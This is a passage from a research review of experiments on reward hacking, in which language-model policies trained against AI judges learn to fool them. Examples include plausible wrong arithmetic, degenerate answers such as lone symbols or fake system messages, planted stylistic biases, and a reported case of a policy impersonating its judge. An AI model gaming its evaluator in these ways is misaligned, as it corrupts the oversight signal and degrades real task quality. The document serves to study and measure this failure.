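| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.70 | 34 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Onset came after 13 to 49 steps, or about 830 to 3,200 sampled answers. Even for the slowest pair, this was only about 400 problems into training. By step 150, the Qwen2.5-3B judge accepted 91% of the smaller policy's answers to new problems, up from 57%, while their accuracy had fallen from 33% to 25%.

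No pair's average accuracy on new problems rose by more than 0.037 at any point. Even that gain may be noise, because it is the best of more than 20 measurements on only 200 problems. Wang then trained both policies with the answer key as the reward. On 500 new problems, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096. The smaller policy gained 0.022, and the interval included zero.

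The judges' rewards seem to have prevented a small improvement in the larger policy. On the 200 problems used in the table, it ended at 0.65 when trained with the answer key and 0.61 with the best judge. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve in 150 steps even with a perfect reward, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges. However, the weakest judges did cause its accuracy to collapse to 0.09 or 0.02, since accuracy stayed at 0.32 with the key.

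A policy's accuracy can collapse even when a weak judge is given the correct answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on GSM8K against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the true answer. The judge's scores climbed steeply, while the policy's accuracy peaked early and then fell sharply.

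### Better samples from the same policy

One of Wang's measurements seems to contradict the flat accuracy. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the answers sampled during training became more accurate at first. With the larger policy and the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the accuracy of these answers rose from 51% to 74%.

The training measurement uses answers in which each word is picked at random according to the policy's probabilities. The test on new problems uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word. A policy may give the right solution its highest probability and still often produce a different one when sampled. If training concentrates probability on solutions the policy already favored, which researchers call sharpening, sampled answers improve but greedy answers don't.

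To test for sharpening, Wang measured the accuracy of the step-50 policies on the same new problems with random sampling and with greedy decoding. With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the larger policy gained 23 points with random sampling and 3.5 points with greedy decoding, and the 3.5-point gain was within the margin of error. The smaller policy gained 13 points with random sampling and 0.4 points with greedy decoding. Two other pairs with rising accuracy showed the same pattern, as did the runs with the answer key. Sharpening is therefore a normal early effect of this training recipe and doesn't indicate exploitation.

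Sharpening would still give users more correct answers in the many systems that sample at random. The accuracy of sampled answers was still improving well after onset. In 33 of 42 runs, the judge passed the 0.3 threshold before this accuracy peaked. For the larger policy and the Qwen2.5-3B judge, onset came at about step 23 and the peak near step 90. A developer who stopped at onset would have lost some of the gain, but by the time sampled accuracy fell, the judge was accepting most wrong answers.

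KL divergence wouldn't have given a reliable stopping point either. The smaller policy reached onset against Qwen2.5-3B at 5 to 7 nats, while the larger policy reached it against Qwen2.5-7B at about 14 to 16 nats. Wang had this measurement for only two of the four runs with the 7B judge. A limit of 10 nats would have stopped training too late for the first pair and earlier than necessary for the second.

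### A wrong answer that passed

At step 57 of a run with the larger policy, the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted a wrong answer to this problem: Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. How many did they draw altogether?

The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 5 + 3 = 8 pictures and Quincy drew 8 + 20 = 28. It then set up the final sum correctly as 5 + 28 + 8, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge's calibrated score, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct, was 0.82. The answer has the expected layout, and a reader would notice the mistake only by redoing the addition.

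Wang examined 220 accepted answers that the program had marked wrong. The first error was a bad plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation, in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. None of the 220 relied on strange text or an appeal to the judge. In most pairs, the accepted wrong answer was shorter than the rejected one.

The policies already made such mistakes before reinforcement learning. On a problem about city populations whose answer is 12,000, the smaller policy initially gave one wrong solution that the Qwen2.5-3B judge scored at 0.15 and another that it scored at 0.32, just enough to pass. At step 22, the policy gave a different wrong solution, in which it calculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550, and the judge scored it at 0.68. GRPO could raise the judge's scores without the policy learning a new trick, by making the mistakes that the judge passed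 more common than the ones it rejected.

The program also marked some correct answers wrong. Wang checked 50 of the larger policy's answers that the Qwen2.5-7B judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong, and 12 were correct. In one, the policy correctly said that Bob could shuck "240 oysters in 2 hours", and the program took the 2 as the final answer. Correcting these errors lowers the fooled fraction for this policy and judge from 0.41 to 0.37. Such errors were rare or absent in the other pairs that Wang checked, so they don't affect the main result.

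### Stronger policies and stronger judges

Wang's policies were tiny by current standards, and the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning. Zhou's models had up to 14 billion parameters but could barely reason in the main experiment. A frontier policy makes fewer mistakes on most problems, which leaves less to exploit, and a frontier judge can work through a solution before deciding. But a more capable policy may find ways to influence a judge that a small one never would, and a longer run gives it more chances to find them. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether onset in a frontier system would come earlier or later than step 49.

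The closest test so far comes from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies debate as a safeguard, but it also reports training a policy against a judge in the ordinary way. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that reasoned at length before answering problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each answer, and the reward was the share of votes in favor. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

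Unlike Wang's policies, this one clearly improved at first. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained with the answer key. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with small reward models. It suggests that training against a judge can improve a capable policy a good deal before exploitation lowers its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues report the timing as a share of the run, so we can't compare the number of steps with Wang's.

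The policy also began to manipulate the judge openly by using authoritative language, declaring problems flawed and inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of answers by the time the run was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Gao and colleagues had thought their own models too weak to manipulate a judge this way. A developer who looked only for the plausible errors that Wang found would have missed the manipulation.

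Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge choose the better of two solutions, as it would for a win rate. The policy exploited the judge faster than when the judge graded one solution at a time, because the choice often depended on things other than correctness. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge less likely to be fooled by a wrong one. The experiment was preliminary, but it gives little reason to think judged win rates are safer than the acceptance rates in the other studies.

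Exploitation didn't appear in one experiment. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters against a judge with about 27 billion, which their company, FuturixAI, had built to return well-calibrated probabilities. The judge never saw the answer key. After 100 steps of 256 answers each, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% reached by training with the answer key. Random rewards produced 72.8%, so the improvement came from the judge's verdicts. The average reward also stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, whereas exploitation would have pushed it above.

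An ordinary judge based on the same model did nearly as well, at 75.5%, and also showed no sign of exploitation, so the special training wasn't essential. The judge did worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, where it estimated the average chance of a correct answer at 28% when the true figure was 17%. But it accepted only 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout, and the policy still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key.

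The policy produced 25,600 answers in the main run, about eight times the number needed to pass the threshold for Wang's most resistant judge. This is evidence against the claim that exploitation always begins within a few thousand answers. But the result comes from a single seed, and 100 steps may have been too few.

### Judge quality or the capability gap

Kenton and colleagues argue that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. If the gap in capability is what matters, each new generation of policies would need a better judge. A good judge might remain usable as policies improve if exploitation instead depends only on how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

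The evidence for the gap comes partly from a second run, in which Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster. But the change both made the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and widened the gap, so either effect could explain the faster exploitation.

Wang tried to separate the two explanations by comparing judge-policy pairs for which they predict different results. He measured the gap, or the judge's advantage over the policy, as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B had an advantage of 2.4 over the smaller policy, while Qwen2.5-7B had an advantage of 1.5 over the larger one. If the gap determined how long a judge lasted, Qwen2.5-3B should have lasted at least as long as Qwen2.5-7B, but it passed the 0.3 threshold at step 17,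 compared with step 45 for Qwen2.5-7B. A similar comparison, between advantages of 1.8 and 1.0, gave onsets of 14 and 23 steps, which also contradicts the gap explanation.

Across all 12 pairs, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply at steps 101 to 150 (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Depth correlated more weakly with the gap, at −0.30. Onset correlated with AUC at 0.51 and with the gap at 0.15, but both intervals included zero.

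The judge's quality seems to explain these numbers better than the gap does, but the evidence isn't conclusive. With only two policies, the gap is the AUC term minus one of two constants, so the two explanations rank the pairs similarly. When Wang compared the correlations directly, the intervals for the differences reached zero for both depth and onset. AUC is also an imperfect predictor across model families. Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B had nearly the same AUC with the smaller policy, but their fooled fractions later reached 0.67 and 0.85.

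The gap explanation predicts that the larger policy will fool a given judge sooner. Comparing the two policies against the same judge tests this more directly, but the result depends on the threshold for the fooled fraction. At a threshold of 0.3, the larger policy fooled three of the four judges tested with both policies later than the smaller one did, and fooled the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, at about the same time. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger policy fooled Qwen2.5-7B at about step 90, and the smaller one at an estimated step 192, which is beyond the end of some runs. The fooled fraction for this judge leveled off just below 0.5, so a small difference in its final level could greatly change when it reaches the threshold.

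The size of the judge relative to the policy can't be the whole explanation either. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was about 16 times as large as their policy, and the ratio was almost the same for Qwen2.5-7B as a judge of Wang's smaller policy. Yet one judge showed no sign of exploitation, and the other ended up accepting 47% of wrong answers. The judge that showed no sign of exploitation had an AUC of about 0.96 on the policy's answers during training, compared with 0.89 for the other judge before training. This fits the view that the judge's quality matters most, but the two studies also used different problems and learning rates, and only Agnihotri and Kapoor used a KL penalty.

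Wang's experiments hardly cover the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy is clearly stronger than the judge. The only judge smaller than its policy, Qwen3-0.6B, was barely weaker, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the policy's 61%. Training against it reached the threshold at step 18, one step later than training the same policy against Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both explanations could be right in different circumstances. The judge's quality could determine the pace while the judge is ahead, and the gap could become important once the policy has clearly overtaken it. To find out, researchers would have to train policies of increasing strength, some far stronger than the judge, against one unchanged judge.

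## Experiments on which flaw is exploited first, and when

A judge usually has many flaws, and a policy in training tends to exploit one of them before the others. A developer who knew in advance which flaw that would be could fix it or choose a different judge. A judge that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers can still be easier to exploit, so accuracy alone is not a reliable way to choose.

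In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to judge whether a mathematical answer matches a reference answer. On difficult cases, the fine-tuned judge accepted 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against each version of the judge. After about 450 iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply, while the score from GPT-4o, the gold measure, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. The two scores did not diverge in this way when the policy was trained against the original, less accurate judge.

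The original judge had the same weakness. When Huang and colleagues submitted answers made only of symbols, it accepted 24% of them, and the fine-tuned version accepted 30%. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that even GPT-4o accepted up to 35% of answers containing only punctuation. Testing the judge alone can reveal such a flaw, but not how often a policy will write answers that trigger it.

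### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues combine the two. GRPO can reinforce a flaw only if the policy produces the output that triggers it and the judge rewards that output. They therefore define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = samples per step × propensity × false-positive rate,

where propensity is the share of the starting policy's outputs that show the pattern. The result is the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per training step at the start.

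In one run with 256 samples per step, 2.13% of the starting policy's answers merely claimed with great authority to be correct. The judge accepted 61% of these, so the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewarded answers per step. The judge accepted 90% of answers that promised a proof and then stopped, but the policy wrote these only 0.59% of the time, so their exposure was about 1.4. The policy exploited the authoritative claims first, at step 60, even though the judge accepted the promised proofs at a higher rate.

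Testing this idea required a policy that produced such answers often enough to measure. The experiment covered 14 patterns of degenerate answers with no real solution, such as stray symbols, gibberish, one-word verdicts, fake system messages and solutions that stopped after the opening words. Only 19 of roughly 175,000 answers from the base policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, matched any of these patterns. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples, mostly its own correct answers, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They trained three versions of the policy so that each pattern appeared once at each rate. This changed the policy's propensity to produce each pattern but left the judges' false-positive rates the same.

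Before reinforcement learning, the researchers measured each judge's false-positive rates on 471 problems and each policy's propensities on 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of what one training run generates. They then did 36 main GRPO runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges that could all see the reference answer. They defined onset as the first evaluation at which wrong but accepted answers of one pattern had risen by at least 5 percentage points, if the rise persisted at the next evaluation 10 steps later.

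### What exposure predicted

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

False-positive rates are still informative. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than an unexploited one 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. Predicting exploitation from a judge's low accuracy on ordinary answers was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Four judges are too few to prove that accurate judges are riskier, and the policy never exploited the most accurate of the four. But it exploited the fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues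 in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate original in only one.

This seems to conflict with Wang's grade-school mathematics experiments, where judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones held up better. The likely explanation is that Wang's policies exploited ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and planning, the same kinds of mistakes the judges had been tested on. Lyu and colleagues also measured accuracy on ordinary answers, but their policies exploited answers that rarely appear among them. Accuracy is a useful guide to how well a judge will hold up only if the test includes the kind of error that training will amplify.

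Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would start. The first exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before onset. If the number needed were fixed, doubling the exposure would halve the number of steps, and the fitted line is very close to that:

log(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(exposure).

An exposure of 2 gives an onset at about step 138, and an exposure of 4 gives one at about step 67.

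Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in these runs, far more than a developer would include by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with only two patterns in each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose pairs for which exposure predicted one pattern and either the false-positive rate or propensity predicted the other. Exposure correctly predicted the result in all six runs. The table shows one run for each pair.

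| Judge and patterns | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** | | | | | |
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 82 | 60 |
| Promised proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | – | none |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** | | | | | |
| Promised proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 84 | 60 |
| Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | – | none |
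| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | |
| Lone symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 62 | 40 |
| Bare opening words | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | – | 50 |

In every run, exploitation began earlier than the central prediction but within the 90% prediction interval. That interval is wide, from step 44 to step 153 in the first example. It would help a developer decide whether a 300-step run is risky, but it is too wide to help them decide when to stop the run.

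The formula applies only to the first exploited pattern. In the last example, answers consisting of bare opening words appeared 10 steps after the lone symbol and had replaced it by step 300. Once most of a policy's answers use the same exploit, most answers in a group earn the reward, and another pattern can become more common only if the judge accepts it even more often. The false-positive rate therefore matters more at that stage.

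Fixing a single flaw doesn't help much either. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to another pattern, and onset came only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

### Runs without planted flaws

In three runs without planting, Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation within 300 steps against their most vulnerable judge. At the base policy's natural rates, exposure would be below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every degenerate answer. Extending the fitted line to that exposure puts onset beyond step 10,000, but this is only a rough guess, because the exploited patterns used to fit the line all had exposures about 70 or more times as high. The study therefore shows which available flaw a policy exploits first, but does not estimate how often ordinary training leads to exploitation.

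Small amounts of contamination occur in practice because developers often fine-tune models on text from other models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which exploited a flaw in the scoring. That small share strongly affected later reinforcement learning, and more contamination led to earlier exploitation.

Some policies also find degenerate answers unaided, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes another case, in which 5 of 10 runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that became fixed within about 170 steps. Three unplanted runs with one small policy showed no exploitation, but this is weak evidence that other policies and judges would give the same result.

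### Why hard prompts matter

Lyu and colleagues split their problems into a hard set, which the base policy solved about 17% of the time, and an easy set, which it solved 76% of the time. All the exploitation happened on the hard set. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 and still didn't spread.

The explanation lies in the advantage, which is an answer's reward after GRPO has scaled it against the rest of its group. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

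√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

On hard problems, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of answers early in training, so an accepted answer had an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, for an advantage of 0.7. Training therefore reinforced a successful exploit more than two and a half times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one.

An exploit can even lose ground on easy problems. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern half the time. On hard problems that is well above the average acceptance rate of 20%, so GRPO makes the pattern more common. On easy problems it is below the average of 64%, so GRPO makes the pattern rarer. Lyu and colleagues built this into a second score,

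propensity × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

which ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99% of the time. They came up with this score as a secondary analysis, and the two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.

Easy prompts don't always prevent exploitation. Wang's larger policy could already solve most of its problems and still learned to fool its judges, probably because plausible wrong solutions earn rewards much more often than degenerate ones. Starting with easy prompts doesn't necessarily help either. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained policies on programming problems with loopholes in the tests and found that an easy-first order led to earlier exploitation than many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct solutions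 compete with the exploit. The rewards in their experiments came from tests rather than a model judge.

### Biases in open-ended answers

Degenerate answers are easy to recognize. A judge's preference for a certain tone or layout is harder to study, because answers with that feature may also be good. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by building an environment called CHERRL, in which they add a known bias to an otherwise ordinary judge. The training reward is

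reward = clean score + 0.5 × b,

where the clean score is the judge's usual rubric score from 0 to 1, and b is 1 if a second judge detects the chosen feature and 0 if not. The policy sees only the total. Because the researchers record the clean score separately, they can see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

The policy was Qwen3-4B and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The four biases favored particular words, a friendly closing tone, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. Wang and colleagues tested each bias on instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset and on medical questions from HealthBench. They defined onset as the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had each passed its threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

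The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478. It didn't exploit tone on VerInstruct or format on HealthBench, probably because those features are rare in the answers there.

| Training data and bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | In-domain score | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VerInstruct** | | | | |
| No added bias | – | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
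| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| **HealthBench** | | | | |
| No added bias | – | – | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with good answers early in training. It is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. For example, if 10% of good answers and 17% of poor ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be 0.54. On both datasets, the policy found biases with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers becomes more frequent as those answers do, before the policy has learned to use it independently of answer quality.

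Self-praise clearly fits this explanation, but the order of the other biases is less certain. When Wang and colleagues used the first 30 steps instead of the first 60 to calculate the ratio, it rose from 0.86 to 1.01 for format and fell from 0.91 to 0.78 for particular words on HealthBench. Onset was less sensitive to the size of the bonus. Doubling the bonus moved onset from step 301 to 262 for format and from step 91 to 70 for particular words.

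How fast a bias spreads after discovery depends on how easily the policy can produce the feature. The favored words on HealthBench went from 20% of answers to 60% in 18 steps. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. When Wang and colleagues directly asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format only 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time.

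The clean score is an imperfect gold measure because the judge that supplies it has its own biases. Two authors checked it by scoring answers from 24 training steps themselves, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. A bonus worth half the scale is probably larger than most natural biases, so the onsets may not be typical of ordinary judges.

### What the policies lost

Separate benchmarks confirm that the policies got worse at their tasks. The in-domain score in the table is from HealthBench for the medical runs and from IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, for the VerInstruct runs. Every exploited bias lowered this score compared with training without the bias. Self-praise lowered it the most, by 9.6 points on IFBench and 11.3 on HealthBench, and left both policies worse than before any training.

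Some of these losses barely showed in Arena-Hard scores, which are judged win rates. The VerInstruct policy that learned self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without bias, and the HealthBench policy that learned a friendly tone scored the same as its unbiased counterpart. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same features. Chance may also contribute, since a score near 10% on 500 prompts has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard could have missed a serious decline in the skill being trained.

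### Frequency and association with quality

To explain early exploitation, Lyu and colleagues emphasize how often an exploit appears and earns a reward (its exposure), while Wang and colleagues emphasize how closely it is associated with good answers. Association can't explain much in the first study, because none of the 14 degenerate patterns accompanies a real solution. In CHERRL, every detected feature earns the same bonus, so differences in the false-positive rate explain little. The two settings without exploitation do fit Lyu and colleagues' explanation, since a rare feature has low exposure.

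*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) examined both causes in the same experiment. The policies solved arithmetic problems, and the checker was correct except that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. When the phrase was common at the start, accuracy collapsed if the phrase usually came with wrong answers, and improved and then stalled if it came with correct ones. Rare phrases could still spread if they were associated with correct answers, but died out if they were associated with wrong ones. A low starting frequency therefore offers less protection when the exploit tends to accompany good work, as a friendly tone or a few favored words might.

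### Audits before training

A developer can estimate exposure by taking a few thousand samples from the policy and testing the judge. But the test has to include the right pattern, and a stronger policy may find one that nobody thought to list. The odds ratio in CHERRL is less useful in advance because it comes from the first 60 steps of training. Wang and colleagues also asked the policy to produce each suspect feature, which requires no training and gives some idea of how fast the feature could spread.

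Testing a judge for specific error patterns is more informative than measuring its overall error rate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that raising the rate of random false positives from 5% to 50% lowered the best test score only from 0.892 to 0.878, when false negatives were rare. A policy can learn to trigger consistent errors but not random ones, and Egashira and colleagues found that fewer consistent errors can do more harm. Training stalled when a checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. When the checker accepted errors in only one direction, there were fewer false positives at the start but the final result was worse, probably because the policy was pushed toward consistently overestimating or underestimating.

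The amount of damage a flawed checker causes is harder to predict than the type. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained policies to explain decisions made by access-control rules, where a program could work out exactly which facts mattered. Before training, they measured how often each flawed checker preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high. One checker, which preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time, rewarded explanations for citing enough facts but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, and the checker's score reached 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The measurements taken before training, combined with a short pilot run, predicted whether a policy would exploit the checker, stop learning, learn less or suffer no harm, but the size of the loss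 varied too much between repetitions to predict.

Onset also depends on the training settings. Prime Intellect, a company that runs reinforcement learning in many domains, argues in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) that exploitation depends partly on training dynamics, not only on a badly specified reward. Deng and colleagues support this with 325 training runs on programming problems. Policies that exploited the tests more often at the start didn't necessarily reach onset sooner. Changing the learning rate, prompt order or number of samples per prompt changed when onset occurred, even when the starting policy was the same.

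They therefore fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters to predict onset, the step at which a 4-billion-parameter model would exploit the tests in half of its answers. For eight new combinations of settings, the predicted median onset was off by 11% on average. Estimating the median from five real runs of the larger model gave a 24% error, because onset varied so much between runs. The simulator also helped them choose prompt orders that roughly doubled the number of steps before onset, without closing any of the loopholes.

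## Training experiments on open-ended tasks

In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues knew the judge's flaw because they had added it. In ordinary training on medical questions or creative writing, nobody knows the judge's flaws in advance, and there is no answer key to check its grades against. Human raters could supply the gold measure, but following a whole training run would take too many verdicts. With 26 criteria per rubric, grading 300 answers at each of 19 checkpoints would take about 148,000 verdicts.

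Researchers therefore usually use a stronger model judge, or a panel of them, as the gold measure. This evidence is weaker than that from the mathematics experiments, which check answers against a key, because text that misleads the training judge may also mislead a stronger one.

### Counting wrongly credited criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that is more accurate but costs more to run. A panel of three frontier models that had no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers. Because the panel also used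 the same rubrics, any difference between its scores and the training judge's comes only from how they applied them.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They define the exploitation rate as

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

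Suppose the judge credits an answer with meeting 10 criteria at step 100. At step 125, it credits the new answer to the same prompt with meeting 12, including 4 that it didn't credit at step 100. If all three panel judges reject the same one of those 4, and the criteria have equal weights, the exploitation rate is 25%.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
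|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Among the criteria the policy learned to get credit for, the share that the weak judge credited wrongly grew during training. The strong judge also credited some criteria wrongly, but that share didn't grow. A credit counts as wrong only if all the panel judges agree that it is, so the true rates could be higher.

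The panel makes mistakes as well. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject, using macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies passes and failures (100 is perfect). The panel's unanimous-rejection rule scored about 80, and so did GPT-OSS-120B alone. The strong training judge therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel did, and some of its apparent errors may be the panel's. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. It was only 4 to 6 points behind GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers, but the final exploitation rate in medicine was about three times as high with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge.

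Quality can keep rising while the exploitation rate is above 50%. In the science run with the weak judge, most new credits were wrong from the first checkpoint, yet the panel's score rose from 0.30 to 0.36 by step 250. The rate covers only the criteria the policy gains between checkpoints, not the ones it loses, so it doesn't measure what share of the net gain is wrong.

The panel's score is a better guide to displacement. For the weak-judge policy in medicine, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then leveled off and ended at 0.36, while the training judge's score kept climbing almost to the last checkpoint. Displacement therefore came at around step 250, after roughly half a million sampled answers. Wang's small policies passed the threshold for fooling their judges within a few thousand answers, but that threshold marks the onset of exploitation rather than displacement. Here the judge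 was already wrongly crediting many criteria at the first checkpoint, yet the policy kept improving until around step 250.

Scores on HealthBench, an external benchmark, followed a similar pattern. Physicians wrote its rubrics, and the grader was GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor on the panel. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain, though Mahmoud and colleagues report a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level.

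The drop of 0.015 within one run is small compared with the noise. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) reports margins of error of about 0.02 for scores on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the same number used here. Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts reduces the error, but Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The difference of 0.039 between the two final policies is more convincing than the drop within one run.

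A repeat of the medical run with the weak judge used policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three sizes. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable policy exploits the same judge faster. However, all three policies belong to one model family, and even the largest is far weaker than a frontier model.

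### How a judge credits what isn't there

Most of the wrongly credited answers were near misses. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the judge's mistake in each of 53,447 cases and sorted the descriptions into three types. These types can be illustrated with a criterion that requires an answer to say that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

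| Type of error | Share of cases | An answer that might wrongly receive credit |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36% | Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass (no mention of dilution) |
| The judge infers something the answer doesn't state | 35% | Mild anemia is common in pregnancy (the reader has to supply the cause) |
| The answer makes a related or vaguer point | 29% | Blood volume changes during pregnancy |

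GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics. A language model described and sorted the errors, however, so some of the similarity could come from how that model describes and sorts them.

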